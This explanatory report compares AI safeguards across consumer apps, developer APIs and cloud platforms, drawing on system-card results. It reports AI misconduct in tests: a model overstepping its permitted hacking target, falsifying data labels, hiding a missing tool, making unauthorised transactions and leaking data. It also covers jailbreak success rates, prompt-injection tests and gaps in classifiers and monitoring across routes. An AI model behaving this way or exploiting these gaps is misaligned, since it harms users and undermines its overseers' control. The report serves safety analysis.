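# AI safeguards that differ between consumer apps, developer APIs and cloud platforms

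## The model, the safeguards around it and the routes by which people reach it

AI safeguards are measures companies use to try to keep an AI model from giving dangerous help, harming the people who use it or taking actions nobody asked for. Developers train some safeguards into the model. Others, such as filters, monitors, age checks and rules for closing accounts, work outside the model, and sometimes a different company runs them.

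Most people use a model through a consumer app, a chat product that the developer runs for the public, such as ChatGPT, Claude or the Gemini app. Other companies reach the same model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. They can also rent it on a cloud platform, where Microsoft, Amazon or Google offers models to its own customers. Safeguards trained into the model are present on all of these access routes, but safeguards around the model exist only where a company has built them and switched them on.

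People can reach a single model by several routes. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users, the OpenAI API, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock within days of each other. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for severe risks. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, so the safeguards between it and malicious users matter a great deal. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17.

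### What training puts in and what companies build around it

A model consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, that turn a request into an answer. The developer adjusts the weights during training, part of which teaches the model to refuse certain requests and handle others with care. This trained behaviour is a model-level safeguard. If Microsoft runs a copy of the weights in its own data centre, that copy has the same safeguard.

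OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document of principles and rules that describe how the company wants its models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Spec. It adds that the Spec "describes the model, not the entire product", and that the product also includes monitoring, policy enforcement and other layers.

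Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's trained refusals, and they sometimes succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of the model without its surrounding protections, using a fixed set of jailbreaks generated by other AI models. Astra refused to give unsafe help in 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, compared with 59.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement, because the attacks were aimed at earlier GPT models. Roughly one attack in twelve still worked on Astra, and OpenAI describes refusals as only one layer of its defences.

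The other layers are system-level safeguards, protections that a company adds around the model. They come in several kinds:

- A real-time classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests and answers as they pass and can block them.
- Monitoring across requests picks up patterns that no single message gives away, such as a cyberattack that someone has cut into harmless-looking steps over several sessions.
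- Adjustable filters screen out harmful kinds of content at a strictness that the business customer can set.
- Account enforcement means that the provider restricts, suspends or bans a customer whose use looks dangerous.
- Age features estimate or check whether a user is a minor, and may then hide sensitive content, suggest breaks or give parents controls.
- Crisis features, such as a banner with a helpline number, appear when a conversation suggests that someone may be in danger.

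How much external safeguards add depends on the model they surround. In its launch post, OpenAI reported results on computer-use tasks it had selected to provoke misbehaviour, with and without Auto-review, an automatic check that can deny an action the model proposes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% without the check and 4.3% with it, where lower is better. Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. Most of Sol's safety on this test therefore came from Auto-review, while nearly all of Astra's came from training. Anyone who ran Sol without Auto-review would have had a much less safe agent than the 4.3% suggests. These are OpenAI's own tasks and they cover one kind of risk, so the ratio would not carry over to, say, help with weapons.

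The distinction between the two levels is also less clear than the terms suggest. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, at which the model refuses most "dual-use" security work (work that can serve attackers and defenders alike). That behaviour is in the weights, but it applies only to accounts that OpenAI has assessed as higher risk. The weights hold no list of those accounts, so something outside the model has to make the assessment and pass on the result. The training for teenagers also depends on outside information. Astra should apply stricter limits when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18", so someone must first establish or predict the user's age. A safeguard like this is present wherever the model is available, but it may not take effect on a route where nobody sends the signal.

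### One request, four routes

Suppose someone asks for working code to exploit a flaw in the software that a hospital's staff use to log in from home. The person could be an extortionist or a security tester hired by the hospital, and either might word the request the same way. OpenAI announced at launch that Astra would help with code review and patching but would refuse to write proof-of-concept exploits such as this one.

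OpenAI handles every step in ChatGPT. Its app takes in the user's text, and its software puts a system prompt ahead of it. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, about the product the model is working in and how it should behave there. OpenAI then runs the model on the combined text. The model can refuse the request, and if it doesn't, OpenAI's classifiers can still block the answer. Because the user has an account, OpenAI can also connect the request with earlier ones and close the account if the pattern looks bad enough.

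On the API, a second company, called the operator, comes between OpenAI and the end user. An operator builds a product on somebody else's model, and an end user is the person who uses that product. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and the legal-software company Harvey are both operators, and both praise Astra in OpenAI's launch post. If the hospital request arrives in an operator's coding assistant, the operator's software receives it first and can either reject it or send it on to OpenAI with the operator's own system prompt. OpenAI runs the model and whatever checks it applies to API traffic. The answer then goes back through the operator, which can still withhold it.

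So two companies handle the text, and either can refuse the request. OpenAI may keep no copy afterwards, under an arrangement called zero data retention. Under what the Model Spec calls the chain of command, OpenAI wants its models to put OpenAI's hard safety rules above anything an operator writes, and an operator's instructions generally above a user's. An operator can change the assistant's tone or confine it to tax law, but should not be able to make it help build a bomb. OpenAI's customer in this arrangement is the operator, which holds the account, and the person asking about the hospital may not have one. OpenAI lets operators attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that allows OpenAI to act against one end user without affecting the others.

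A cloud platform can take OpenAI out of the exchange. According to Microsoft's data terms for the class of models that includes OpenAI's, Microsoft hosts these models in its own Azure environment, the models do not interact with any service OpenAI operates, and OpenAI has no access to prompts or answers. The terms were last revised in October 2025 and predate Astra. When the hospital request comes in from an operator on Azure, Microsoft's systems filter it in real time, run the model and look for signs of abuse. Authorised Microsoft employees may read what those systems flag. OpenAI cannot block the request or ban the person behind it. Its influence is limited to the refusals it trained into Astra and whatever it has agreed with Microsoft.

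Bedrock, the platform of Amazon's cloud company AWS, works similarly. In its developer guide to Bedrock, written shortly before Astra arrived there, OpenAI says that AWS manages the deployment and, under the default and no-retention settings, does not share the content of requests or answers with OpenAI. According to the guide, AWS staff also have no technical means of reading customers' prompts, except in cases of suspected images of child sexual abuse. On this route, "seeing" a request therefore mostly means processing it with software. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the operator responsible for its end users' inputs and the resulting outputs. AWS can ask the operator to explain suspicious use, and can suspend its access to a model or to all of Bedrock.

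The company that bills a customer does not always run the model. According to a question-and-answer page on Microsoft's documentation site, Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft Foundry, the Azure service that also carries Astra, run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages, while Microsoft handles identity, billing and the interface. A customer who uses both Astra and Claude through Foundry would therefore be sending text to two different companies. Customers can also set up ChatGPT Work and Codex, two OpenAI products, to use the copy of Astra on Bedrock, according to AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026). They then type into OpenAI's software and get answers from a model that AWS runs.

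Two products can also offer different models under the same name. OpenAI says in the launch post that GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT's ordinary chat is "slightly different" from the Sol in its API, and that its published test results may not quite match what ChatGPT produces, because the system prompts and tools are different. OpenAI does not say how large the differences are or whether any of them affects safety.

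### What a system card is, and what "safe" can refer to

The public evidence about a model's safety comes mostly from its system card, which some companies call a model card. The developer publishes it at launch to describe what the model can do, which risks the developer examined, how the tests went and what safeguards it put in place. Astra's card covers topics including jailbreaks, teenagers' conversations, biology, hacking and the model's conduct when it works unsupervised. Outside organisations carried out some of the tests, with SecureBio, a nonprofit, working on biology and the security company Irregular on hacking. The rest of the card is OpenAI's account of its own product, and OpenAI amended the card on three dates in the first month.

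The cloud companies rely on that account, so a bank that buys Astra from AWS or Microsoft and wants to know whether it is safe will end up reading OpenAI's tests. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for Bedrock customers, gives prices, regions and technical limits, and refers readers to OpenAI's Deployment Safety Hub for more. In its launch post, Microsoft repeated that OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model. It then listed the filters, monitoring and access controls with which Foundry "complements that model-level work", and reminded customers that they are responsible for selecting and configuring these safeguards.

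The bank can draw different conclusions from the claim "the model is safe" depending on what it covers. It can mean that the trained weights behave well on their own. OpenAI makes this kind of claim when it reports that Astra, faced with a difficult or impossible hacking task, never went beyond the target it had permission to attack, while Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. The bank can reasonably expect that tendency in its own copy, allowing for different instructions and tools. The claim can also mean that one product is safe, such as ChatGPT with its classifiers, age features and account bans all running, in which case the bank learns rather little about a copy on Bedrock. Or it can mean that Astra is safe wherever it is sold. Testing the weights alone or ChatGPT alone can't establish this, because it depends on what Microsoft, AWS and thousands of operators have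 set up.

Developers seldom specify which of these they mean. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary for Astra's launch, puts greater resistance to jailbreaks, which comes from training, in the same numbered list as new monitoring that OpenAI runs alongside the model. In another launch post, OpenAI describes the training and the "automated checks designed to block harmful responses" in one sentence. A reader who uses Astra through a cloud platform cannot tell from these statements which protections come with it, though both statements may well be true.

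In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to refuse only the bad requests. A phishing email, for example, reads like any other email about a deadline. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would have to refuse ordinary emails too. They conclude that defences against misuse must mostly sit outside the model. They add that whoever hosts a closed model can monitor queries over time, which they consider technically far easier than building safety into the model. They make exceptions for content that is bad in itself, such as sexual images of children. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the blanket claim.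 It argues that some measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that sorting them takes judgement.

The reply seems right about Astra's record of staying within its permitted target, because a model can stray without a malicious user and training evidently helped a great deal. The hospital request supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Astra's launch setting refused both the extortionist and the tester because they type the same request, and OpenAI admitted that its extra checks would sometimes hinder legitimate defensive work. Someone has to know who is asking in order to help the tester and stop the extortionist, and on most of these routes OpenAI is not the party that knows.

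*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes downstream safety, the traditional practice in safety engineering, from upstream safety, which is more typical of work on frontier AI. Downstream safety assesses a system in the setting where it will be used, such as a self-driving car on the roads and in the weather it will meet, under the speed limits that apply there. Upstream safety typically examines dangers apart from any particular use. A jailbreak test on Astra with its production safeguards off is upstream evidence. The risk at the hospital is downstream, and also depends on which company received the request and which safeguards that company had switched on.

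## How system cards state which products and endpoints their claims cover

A test result may not apply to the copy of Astra that receives the hospital request, depending on what the testers had switched on. Developers often state this in the system card, but sometimes far from the score, in a line above a table or in a separate chapter on safeguards. Astra's card contains dozens of tests, and the conditions vary between them.

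The claims come in four kinds, and OpenAI's documents on Astra contain all of them:

- Some claims cover the bare model. OpenAI ran its main set of difficult conversations "on the model without system-level safeguards".
- Others cover the model with a particular safeguard running. OpenAI ran its tests on self-harm and violence a second time "with safety context, a system-level safeguard" that combines warning signs from several conversations.
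- A claim can also cover one product. OpenAI estimated how often Astra would misbehave in Codex, its coding agent, from a "deployment simulation of internal Codex traffic".
- The rest give no scope. In its launch summary, OpenAI states that Astra "is significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and mentions neither a route nor a safeguard.

Results from testing a model without product safeguards are the easiest to apply to other ways of accessing it, but they don't guarantee a minimum standard of behaviour. The model may behave worse than it did in OpenAI's tests if an operator gives it unusual instructions or access to a payments system.

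A test result obtained with safeguards on applies only where the same safeguards are on, so readers need to know which ones were used. OpenAI is fairly clear about its tests on teenagers' conversations, which it ran "with U18 protections in place". It is vaguer about a test by Gray Swan, a company that checks AI systems by attacking them. The test used malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads while it works, against a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" (a saved version) of Astra. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Sol. OpenAI does not list the safeguards or give a result without them, so a Bedrock customer can't tell how much of the improvement would remain on Bedrock.

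Claims about a specific product are narrower. Google's 2025 scores for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think came from the Gemini app, so they describe the model with whatever prompts and filters the app had at the time. xAI gave separate scores for Grok 4 on its API and on the web. OpenAI produced its Codex result by replaying 54,218 tasks from its own staff with Codex's software and system prompt. A monitoring model flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, because its customers' use differs from its own.

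Sometimes a system card names a product only as the source of the test questions. OpenAI measured Astra's factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong, but it does not state whether Astra had ChatGPT's system prompt and tools during the test.

A system card's summary can also describe broader coverage than its detailed sections. At the top of the card, OpenAI says that misalignment monitoring, which watches for agents that go beyond what their users asked, covers "all tool-using inference involved in our external deployment of Astra". Further down, OpenAI lists the interfaces that have this monitoring and excludes Chat Completions, where Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time. Neither passage makes clear whether a copy of Astra that AWS runs counts as part of "our external deployment".

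### The conditions behind Astra's scores

OpenAI built its main set of difficult conversations from real usage, choosing cases that its existing models had not handled well. Each score is the share of responses that break none of OpenAI's policies. OpenAI left the safeguards off during these tests "to ensure the model's underlying behavior meets our safety bar". An operator on any route can use the scores to compare Astra with Sol, but not to estimate how often its own product will give a bad answer. The conversations are much harder than ordinary traffic, and OpenAI warns against reading the scores that way.

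The tests on self-harm and violence are more useful to someone choosing a route. In these conversations, typically no single message reveals the risk, so the model has to recognize it from the whole exchange. OpenAI ran the tests with and without safety context, so the results separate the effect of training from that of the surrounding system. Astra made significant gains on all the sets. OpenAI does not state whether safety context runs on the API. It would be hard to provide on Azure, where OpenAI receives no conversations.

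The jailbreak scores are also for the bare model. Besides the cybersecurity result, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 98.2% of attacks in the most severe biology category, compared with 10.3% for Sol, and 98.3% of attacks on severe violence, compared with 48.3% for Sol. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of training, so the scores don't only measure resistance to attackers used in training.

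These figures are per attack, and an attacker who fails can try again. If each cybersecurity attempt on the bare model had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests will fail however often someone repeats them, but the number of tries still matters. OpenAI ran a second test in which the attacker adapts over several turns, and a model passes only if it withstands every one of a fixed number of attempts. Astra again did better than earlier models. In practice, the number of attempts an attacker gets depends on whether a company notices the pattern and closes the account, and on Azure or Bedrock that company isn't OpenAI.

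Other tests covered the model and its safeguards together. OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, found some that got the model to help develop exploits, and added mitigations. Four private organisations also attacked Astra through a special testing API that showed them which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. These results are fairly good evidence that the safeguards resist jailbreaks for customers of OpenAI's own API, but much weaker evidence for cloud customers. OpenAI does not state whether its mitigations changed the model's weights or only OpenAI's own classifiers.

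SecureBio used several versions of Astra in its biology tests. To measure what the model can do, it tested a pre-release version and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual biology refusals, with OpenAI's production classifiers off. The pre-release version scored 57.8% on a virology test, excluding questions it refused. The helpful-only version was given published papers and told to rebuild the biological AI models they describe. It reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Operators can't order the helpful-only version, which is a testing tool, but its results are relevant to every access route because they indicate how much help Astra could give if somebody got past all of its refusal training.

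To measure refusals, SecureBio switched to a configuration with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse (Sol refused 66.2%) and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones (Sol allowed 99%). SecureBio counted both outright blocks and answers with no real substance as refusals, so the 82.9% may reflect both the model's own behavior and the filters. SecureBio had access to two safeguarded configurations, and OpenAI does not state whether either matches the one used in ChatGPT, the API or a cloud platform.

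OpenAI's own biology test assessed the model's responses alone and gave Astra 0.998 out of 1 on severe requests. This score is not directly comparable with SecureBio's 82.9%, because the two organisations used different questions and criteria. Readers who overlook the test conditions could wrongly conclude that Astra is safer without its filters.

Some of the tests are closer to what API and cloud customers get than to what ChatGPT users get. OpenAI tested honesty without the "standard developer prompt present in all first-party surfaces", which discourages deception in its own products. One honesty test gives the model a task that would normally need a search tool, but the tool is unavailable, and the model fails if its final answer doesn't disclose this. In figures that OpenAI added in late September, Sol failed 77.8% of the time at its highest reasoning setting and Astra 1.6%. The test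 is artificial, but Sol's failure rate is a serious concern for operators who still run it without honesty instructions in their prompts.

Instructions also had a large effect in tests set in workplace software such as email and sales tools. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. The table shows how often each model caused an unwanted outcome.

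| Outcome | Sol without the policy | Sol with it | Astra without the policy | Astra with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

As with Auto-review, Sol depended far more than Astra on the safeguards OpenAI had added. OpenAI labels the results obtained with the policy as "default for users". But the policy is part of the agent's instructions, so an operator building an agent on a cloud platform would presumably have to write a similar policy or accept rates closer to those without it. For data leaks on Astra, the policy made no real difference.

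The same weights can behave differently in two OpenAI products. On September 29, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card covering dots, always-on agents that run on Astra. One test places an agent near a message board full of instructions to misbehave. In the original version of the test, Astra engaged with the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions. In the dots version, it never engaged with the board. OpenAI had given dots a confirmation policy that restricts contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it, which probably explains at least part of the difference. Customers who use Astra to build an always-on assistant on Bedrock have to supply their own policy.

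The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the API did not always return summaries of Astra's reasoning. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. The institute intends to use these summaries for monitoring during its cyber tests. Operators who monitor their agents the same way would have the same gaps if the problem continued after launch.

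The version tested may also differ from the one released. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, tested a "near-final, representative version" for three days. In a simulated research task, that version falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. OpenAI notes that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. The differences between versions are probably small, but an operator who still runs an older version of Sol can't be sure that the comparison figures describe it.

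In the main body of the card, OpenAI discusses ChatGPT, Codex and two of its API interfaces by name but says nothing specific about Azure or Bedrock. Azure customers therefore have to work out which results apply to them. The bare-model scores broadly apply, but SecureBio's refusal results and the private organisations' failed attacks apply only if Microsoft's filters do the same job as OpenAI's, which OpenAI does not report testing.

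OpenAI has also qualified some claims since publication. On September 9 it added a warning to the chapter on alignment, meaning how well the model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI now states that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is particularly relevant to cloud customers, whose settings OpenAI did not test. On September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs.

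### Anthropic's two names for one model

Anthropic uses product names to indicate part of the scope. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is available for general use and has extra safeguards that stop it doing certain risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The current versions follow the same arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, and organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos. A reader learns less from OpenAI's naming, because it uses the name Astra for three settings: the standard model, a stricter setting for suspicious accounts and a looser one for vetted security teams.

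It is easy to attach a score to the wrong configuration, even when there are two names. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and two days later it corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also noted that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards, which suggests that a description of safeguards can go out of date within days.

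Commentators may drop the distinction on purpose. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the newest card, calls the model Mythos by default and mentions Fable only where the difference matters. That is reasonable when discussing the weights but riskier when discussing biology, where the two configurations differ most. In an exercise that Mowshowitz quotes from the card, teams used Mythos 5.2 on problems involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, another current Anthropic model. A Fable customer would probably not get the same help, because Fable's biology safeguards are on.

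The product also affected that exercise. The teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed at least partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" and not necessarily to the model's ability. The same model might have helped the teams more in a product that worked better. The test was meant to find the upper limit of what the model can do, so its result may be too low, and an operator with better tools could get closer to that limit.

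Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports tests of the model as an agent in Claude Code, the company's coding tool, and in computer-use settings, "without the additional safeguards we apply in production". The Claude Code results therefore describe the model without protections that customers would normally have. Of the models Anthropic evaluated, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with harmless and dual-use security tasks and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests.

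In the same summary, Anthropic describes the cyber safeguards around Opus 5.5 as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1. It has temporarily given them a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. The classifiers may well catch most of what the model lets through, but the model's low refusal rate matters a great deal on any route where those classifiers are absent or weaker.

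Cloud companies repeat these claims in shorter form. Amazon announced that Fable 5 was available on Bedrock and on Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service for using Claude through Amazon. Its sentence promising "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use" didn't distinguish between the two services. For Fable 5.1, AWS (2026) states that Anthropic's extra policies on data retention, safety review and access apply to such models "wherever they're offered". Few scope statements are as explicit about routes, but this one concerns how the companies handle customers and their data, so it doesn't establish that a test result from one route is valid on another.

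### The promise to protect the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter rules in its policy on severe risks. The security part of ASL-3 commits Anthropic to protecting the model's weights against most would-be thieves, including corporate espionage teams. Offering the model through a cloud platform adds a risk of theft, because the weights then sit on another company's machines.

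Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there later that year that Anthropic was probably not keeping this commitment. Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by companies such as Amazon and Google, so the weights can only be as secure as those companies make them. Habryka doubted that Anthropic could stop a determined espionage team inside one of these companies, since the company controls the buildings and hardware. Anthropic's security chief replied that the ASL-3 protections cover every environment where Anthropic deploys its models, including partners' clouds, and that it had made no exceptions, but declined to discuss particular partnerships.

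The reply makes clear that Anthropic intends the promise to cover cloud platforms. Habryka questioned whether the protections would hold against the cloud host itself. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing what Anthropic and its partners have agreed.

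## Real-time classifiers that block requests and answers

A real-time classifier can still stop the hospital request after a jailbreak has got past the model's trained refusals. It is usually much smaller than the main model and has a narrower job, which is to judge whether a piece of text belongs to a forbidden category. A typical exchange goes as follows:

1. The company running the model gathers everything the model is about to process, including the system prompt, the conversation so far, any attached files and the new message.
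2. An input classifier scores this text for how dangerous it looks. If the score is above a threshold, the main model never answers.
3. Otherwise the main model starts its answer, and an output classifier scores the text as it grows. It can cut the answer off halfway.
4. The company's software sends something in place of the blocked answer, such as an error code, a notice or an answer from a different model.

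The text checked in the first step can include things the user never wrote. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable also cover the assistant's memory, search results and material from connected services, so a web page the model opened can trigger a block.

Output classifiers are weaker when answers appear word by word, because the user has already read whatever came before the classifier stopped the answer. Anthropic tells operators to discard these partial answers, but an attacker who uses the API directly has no reason to do so.

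The threshold is hard to set because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and a classifier catches 99% of dangerous requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 in every 100 blocks would be mistakes. Raising the threshold reduces these mistakes but lets more dangerous requests through.

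### OpenAI's fast and slow checks

Running a careful classifier on every message would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI uses two stages. In the system it described for GPT-5 in 2025, a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower language model, called a reasoning monitor, identifies which part of OpenAI's list of biological threats the answer falls under, which determines whether the user may see it. A student's question about cell division would trigger the first check and should pass the second.

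The two checks together produce far fewer false alarms than the topic classifier would alone. If the topic classifier flags 5% of harmless requests and the monitor wrongly blocks 2% of those, only 0.1% of harmless requests are blocked (0.05 × 0.02). But the monitor never receives the dangerous requests that the topic classifier misses, and it misses some of the rest. If the topic classifier catches 95% of dangerous requests and the monitor catches 90% of those, together they stop 85.5%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why it makes sense to keep the first check broad and use the second for fine distinctions.

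OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which can pause an answer while the model is still producing it. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it generates each word, and a classifier can examine them for signs of a dangerous subject before the answer is complete. The pause presumably gives a slower check time to finish before more of the answer reaches the user.

Any operator can put its own text classifier in front of a model, but only the company that hosts the model can read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. On Azure, an activation classifier could therefore work only if Microsoft ran it. The classifier would also have to suit the particular model, because activations mean different things in different models.

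### Cyber checks in the API and in Codex

OpenAI's safeguards can differ even between two services that it runs itself. The company warns in *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for API customers, that its API safeguards "differ from those used in Codex".

On the API, OpenAI runs additional automated checks on models that it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, which would include Astra. These checks look for suspicious activity in a customer's traffic. If the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI temporarily limits access to the model and returns an error labelled "cyber_policy". For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also acts on individual requests, and the error can arrive partway through an answer.

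The hospital request might therefore fail immediately for an operator with zero data retention. For another operator, these checks might only count the request towards the threshold, though the model could still refuse it or OpenAI's other classifiers could block it.

Codex is a finished product, and OpenAI builds some protections into it, including a sandbox that restricts what the agent can reach on a computer or network. OpenAI describes the sandbox as separate from the API's cyber checks. A company that builds a rival coding agent on the API gets the checks but has to supply its own sandbox, and OpenAI advises such companies to enforce their own limits on files and networks.

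Those limits matter because the API checks target suspicious hacking activity, and an agent can do damage in many ways that don't resemble hacking. OpenAI says that it is still calibrating the checks and that they may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work, but it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic.

### Anthropic's move from a narrow filter to a wide margin

Anthropic introduced its input and output classifiers in May 2025 as part of ASL-3, a set of rules that also covers protecting Claude Opus 4's weights from theft. It called them Constitutional Classifiers after the list of rules, or "constitution", that defines what they should block and allow. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

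Anthropic wanted the classifiers to prevent anyone from extracting a long chain of instructions that would help with such a weapon from beginning to end. It did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. It concentrated on "universal" jailbreaks, which repeatedly get past the safeguards across many questions, rather than trying to stop every jailbreak. If somebody found a new jailbreak, Anthropic planned to generate artificial variations on it and use them to train a better classifier.

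Anthropic went much further with Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it set the cyber classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. Anthropic calls this zone of harmless but blocked requests a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The hospital request would fall well inside the forbidden area. A programmer's question about why a login page crashes on long passwords might fall in the margin and be blocked too.

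The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow and move the boundary only a little, so the attacker gets a harmless answer that the classifier would otherwise have blocked. This is plausible for jailbreaks that disguise one request at a time, but a universal jailbreak would get past the margin however wide it was. At the end of June, Anthropic reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but acknowledged that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

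The classifiers on Fable 5 and 5.1 cover weapons and hacking, and now also block attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which a competitor could use to train its own model, and a narrow set of tasks in developing advanced AI. Anthropic's commercial terms already restricted the use of Claude to develop competing models, so these classifiers protect its business as well as the public.

Anthropic at first enforced the restriction on AI development covertly. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card on measures that "limit Claude's effectiveness" on tasks such as building the infrastructure to train large models. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the model had failed or Anthropic had limited it. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company dropped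 the covert limits within a day or so of the launch, after developers accused it of "secret sabotage". These requests now get a visible block like the others.

Because blocks are visible, an operator can count them on the API and on Bedrock and see whether the two routes differ, but it would struggle to detect a safeguard that only made the answers worse.

### What happens after a block

When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps sent blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. The apps still switch models by default for Fable 5 and 5.1. Requests that look like offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8, and those about biology and chemistry now go to the newer Opus 5. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the Opus model unless the user switches back. Users who prefer to rephrase a blocked request can turn switching off, and a block then pauses the conversation.

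Operators have to arrange this themselves. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, the operator's software receives an ordinary successful response with the reason "refusal" and the category of the block. AWS tells customers to treat refusals as a "primary response path", meaning a normal outcome their software must be ready for, because Fable refuses at "materially higher" rates than earlier Claude models. If the operator ignores this advice, the end user may see an empty reply.

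The Claude API returns the same code. Operators there can switch on a setting that makes Anthropic automatically retry blocked requests on another model. In June, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* listed automatic retries as available on the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS, but not on Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. By late November, it also listed one of Google Cloud's two Claude offerings, the one Anthropic manages. Operators on other platforms can install Anthropic's software kit, which sends the retry from their own side, or write the retry themselves.

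| Route | What follows a block on Fable 5 or 5.1 | Who arranges a second try |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's apps | An Opus model answers, with a notice | Anthropic, unless the user turns it off |
| Claude API | The operator's software receives "refusal" | Anthropic, if the operator switches it on |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | The operator's software receives "refusal" | Anthropic, if the operator switches it on |
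| Amazon Bedrock | The operator's software receives "refusal" | The operator |

These differences affect convenience more than safety, because Fable's answer stays blocked on all four routes and the second model has its own safeguards. The risk is that the operator could send the blocked request to another company's model with weaker refusals, which nothing in the code prevents.

End users of an operator's product may also not know which model answered them. After one block, Anthropic may send later requests in the same conversation directly to the substitute model for about an hour. It names the model in its response to the operator, who decides whether to pass this information on to the user. Someone paying for a Fable-based assistant could therefore receive answers from Opus without realising it.

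Automatic retries can also distort safety tests. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool Inspect, explains that the tool supports retries only on Anthropic's own API and ignores the setting on Bedrock, Vertex AI and Azure. With retries on, the same test would measure a mix of Fable and Opus on Anthropic's API but only Fable on the other platforms. Inspect records which model gave each answer, so testers can separate the two models' answers.

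According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, the "refusal" code appears both when a classifier blocks the exchange and when the model itself declines. The accompanying category identifies which classifier blocked the exchange, so an operator who records only the code cannot distinguish refusals trained into the model's weights from blocks by classifiers that Anthropic added separately.

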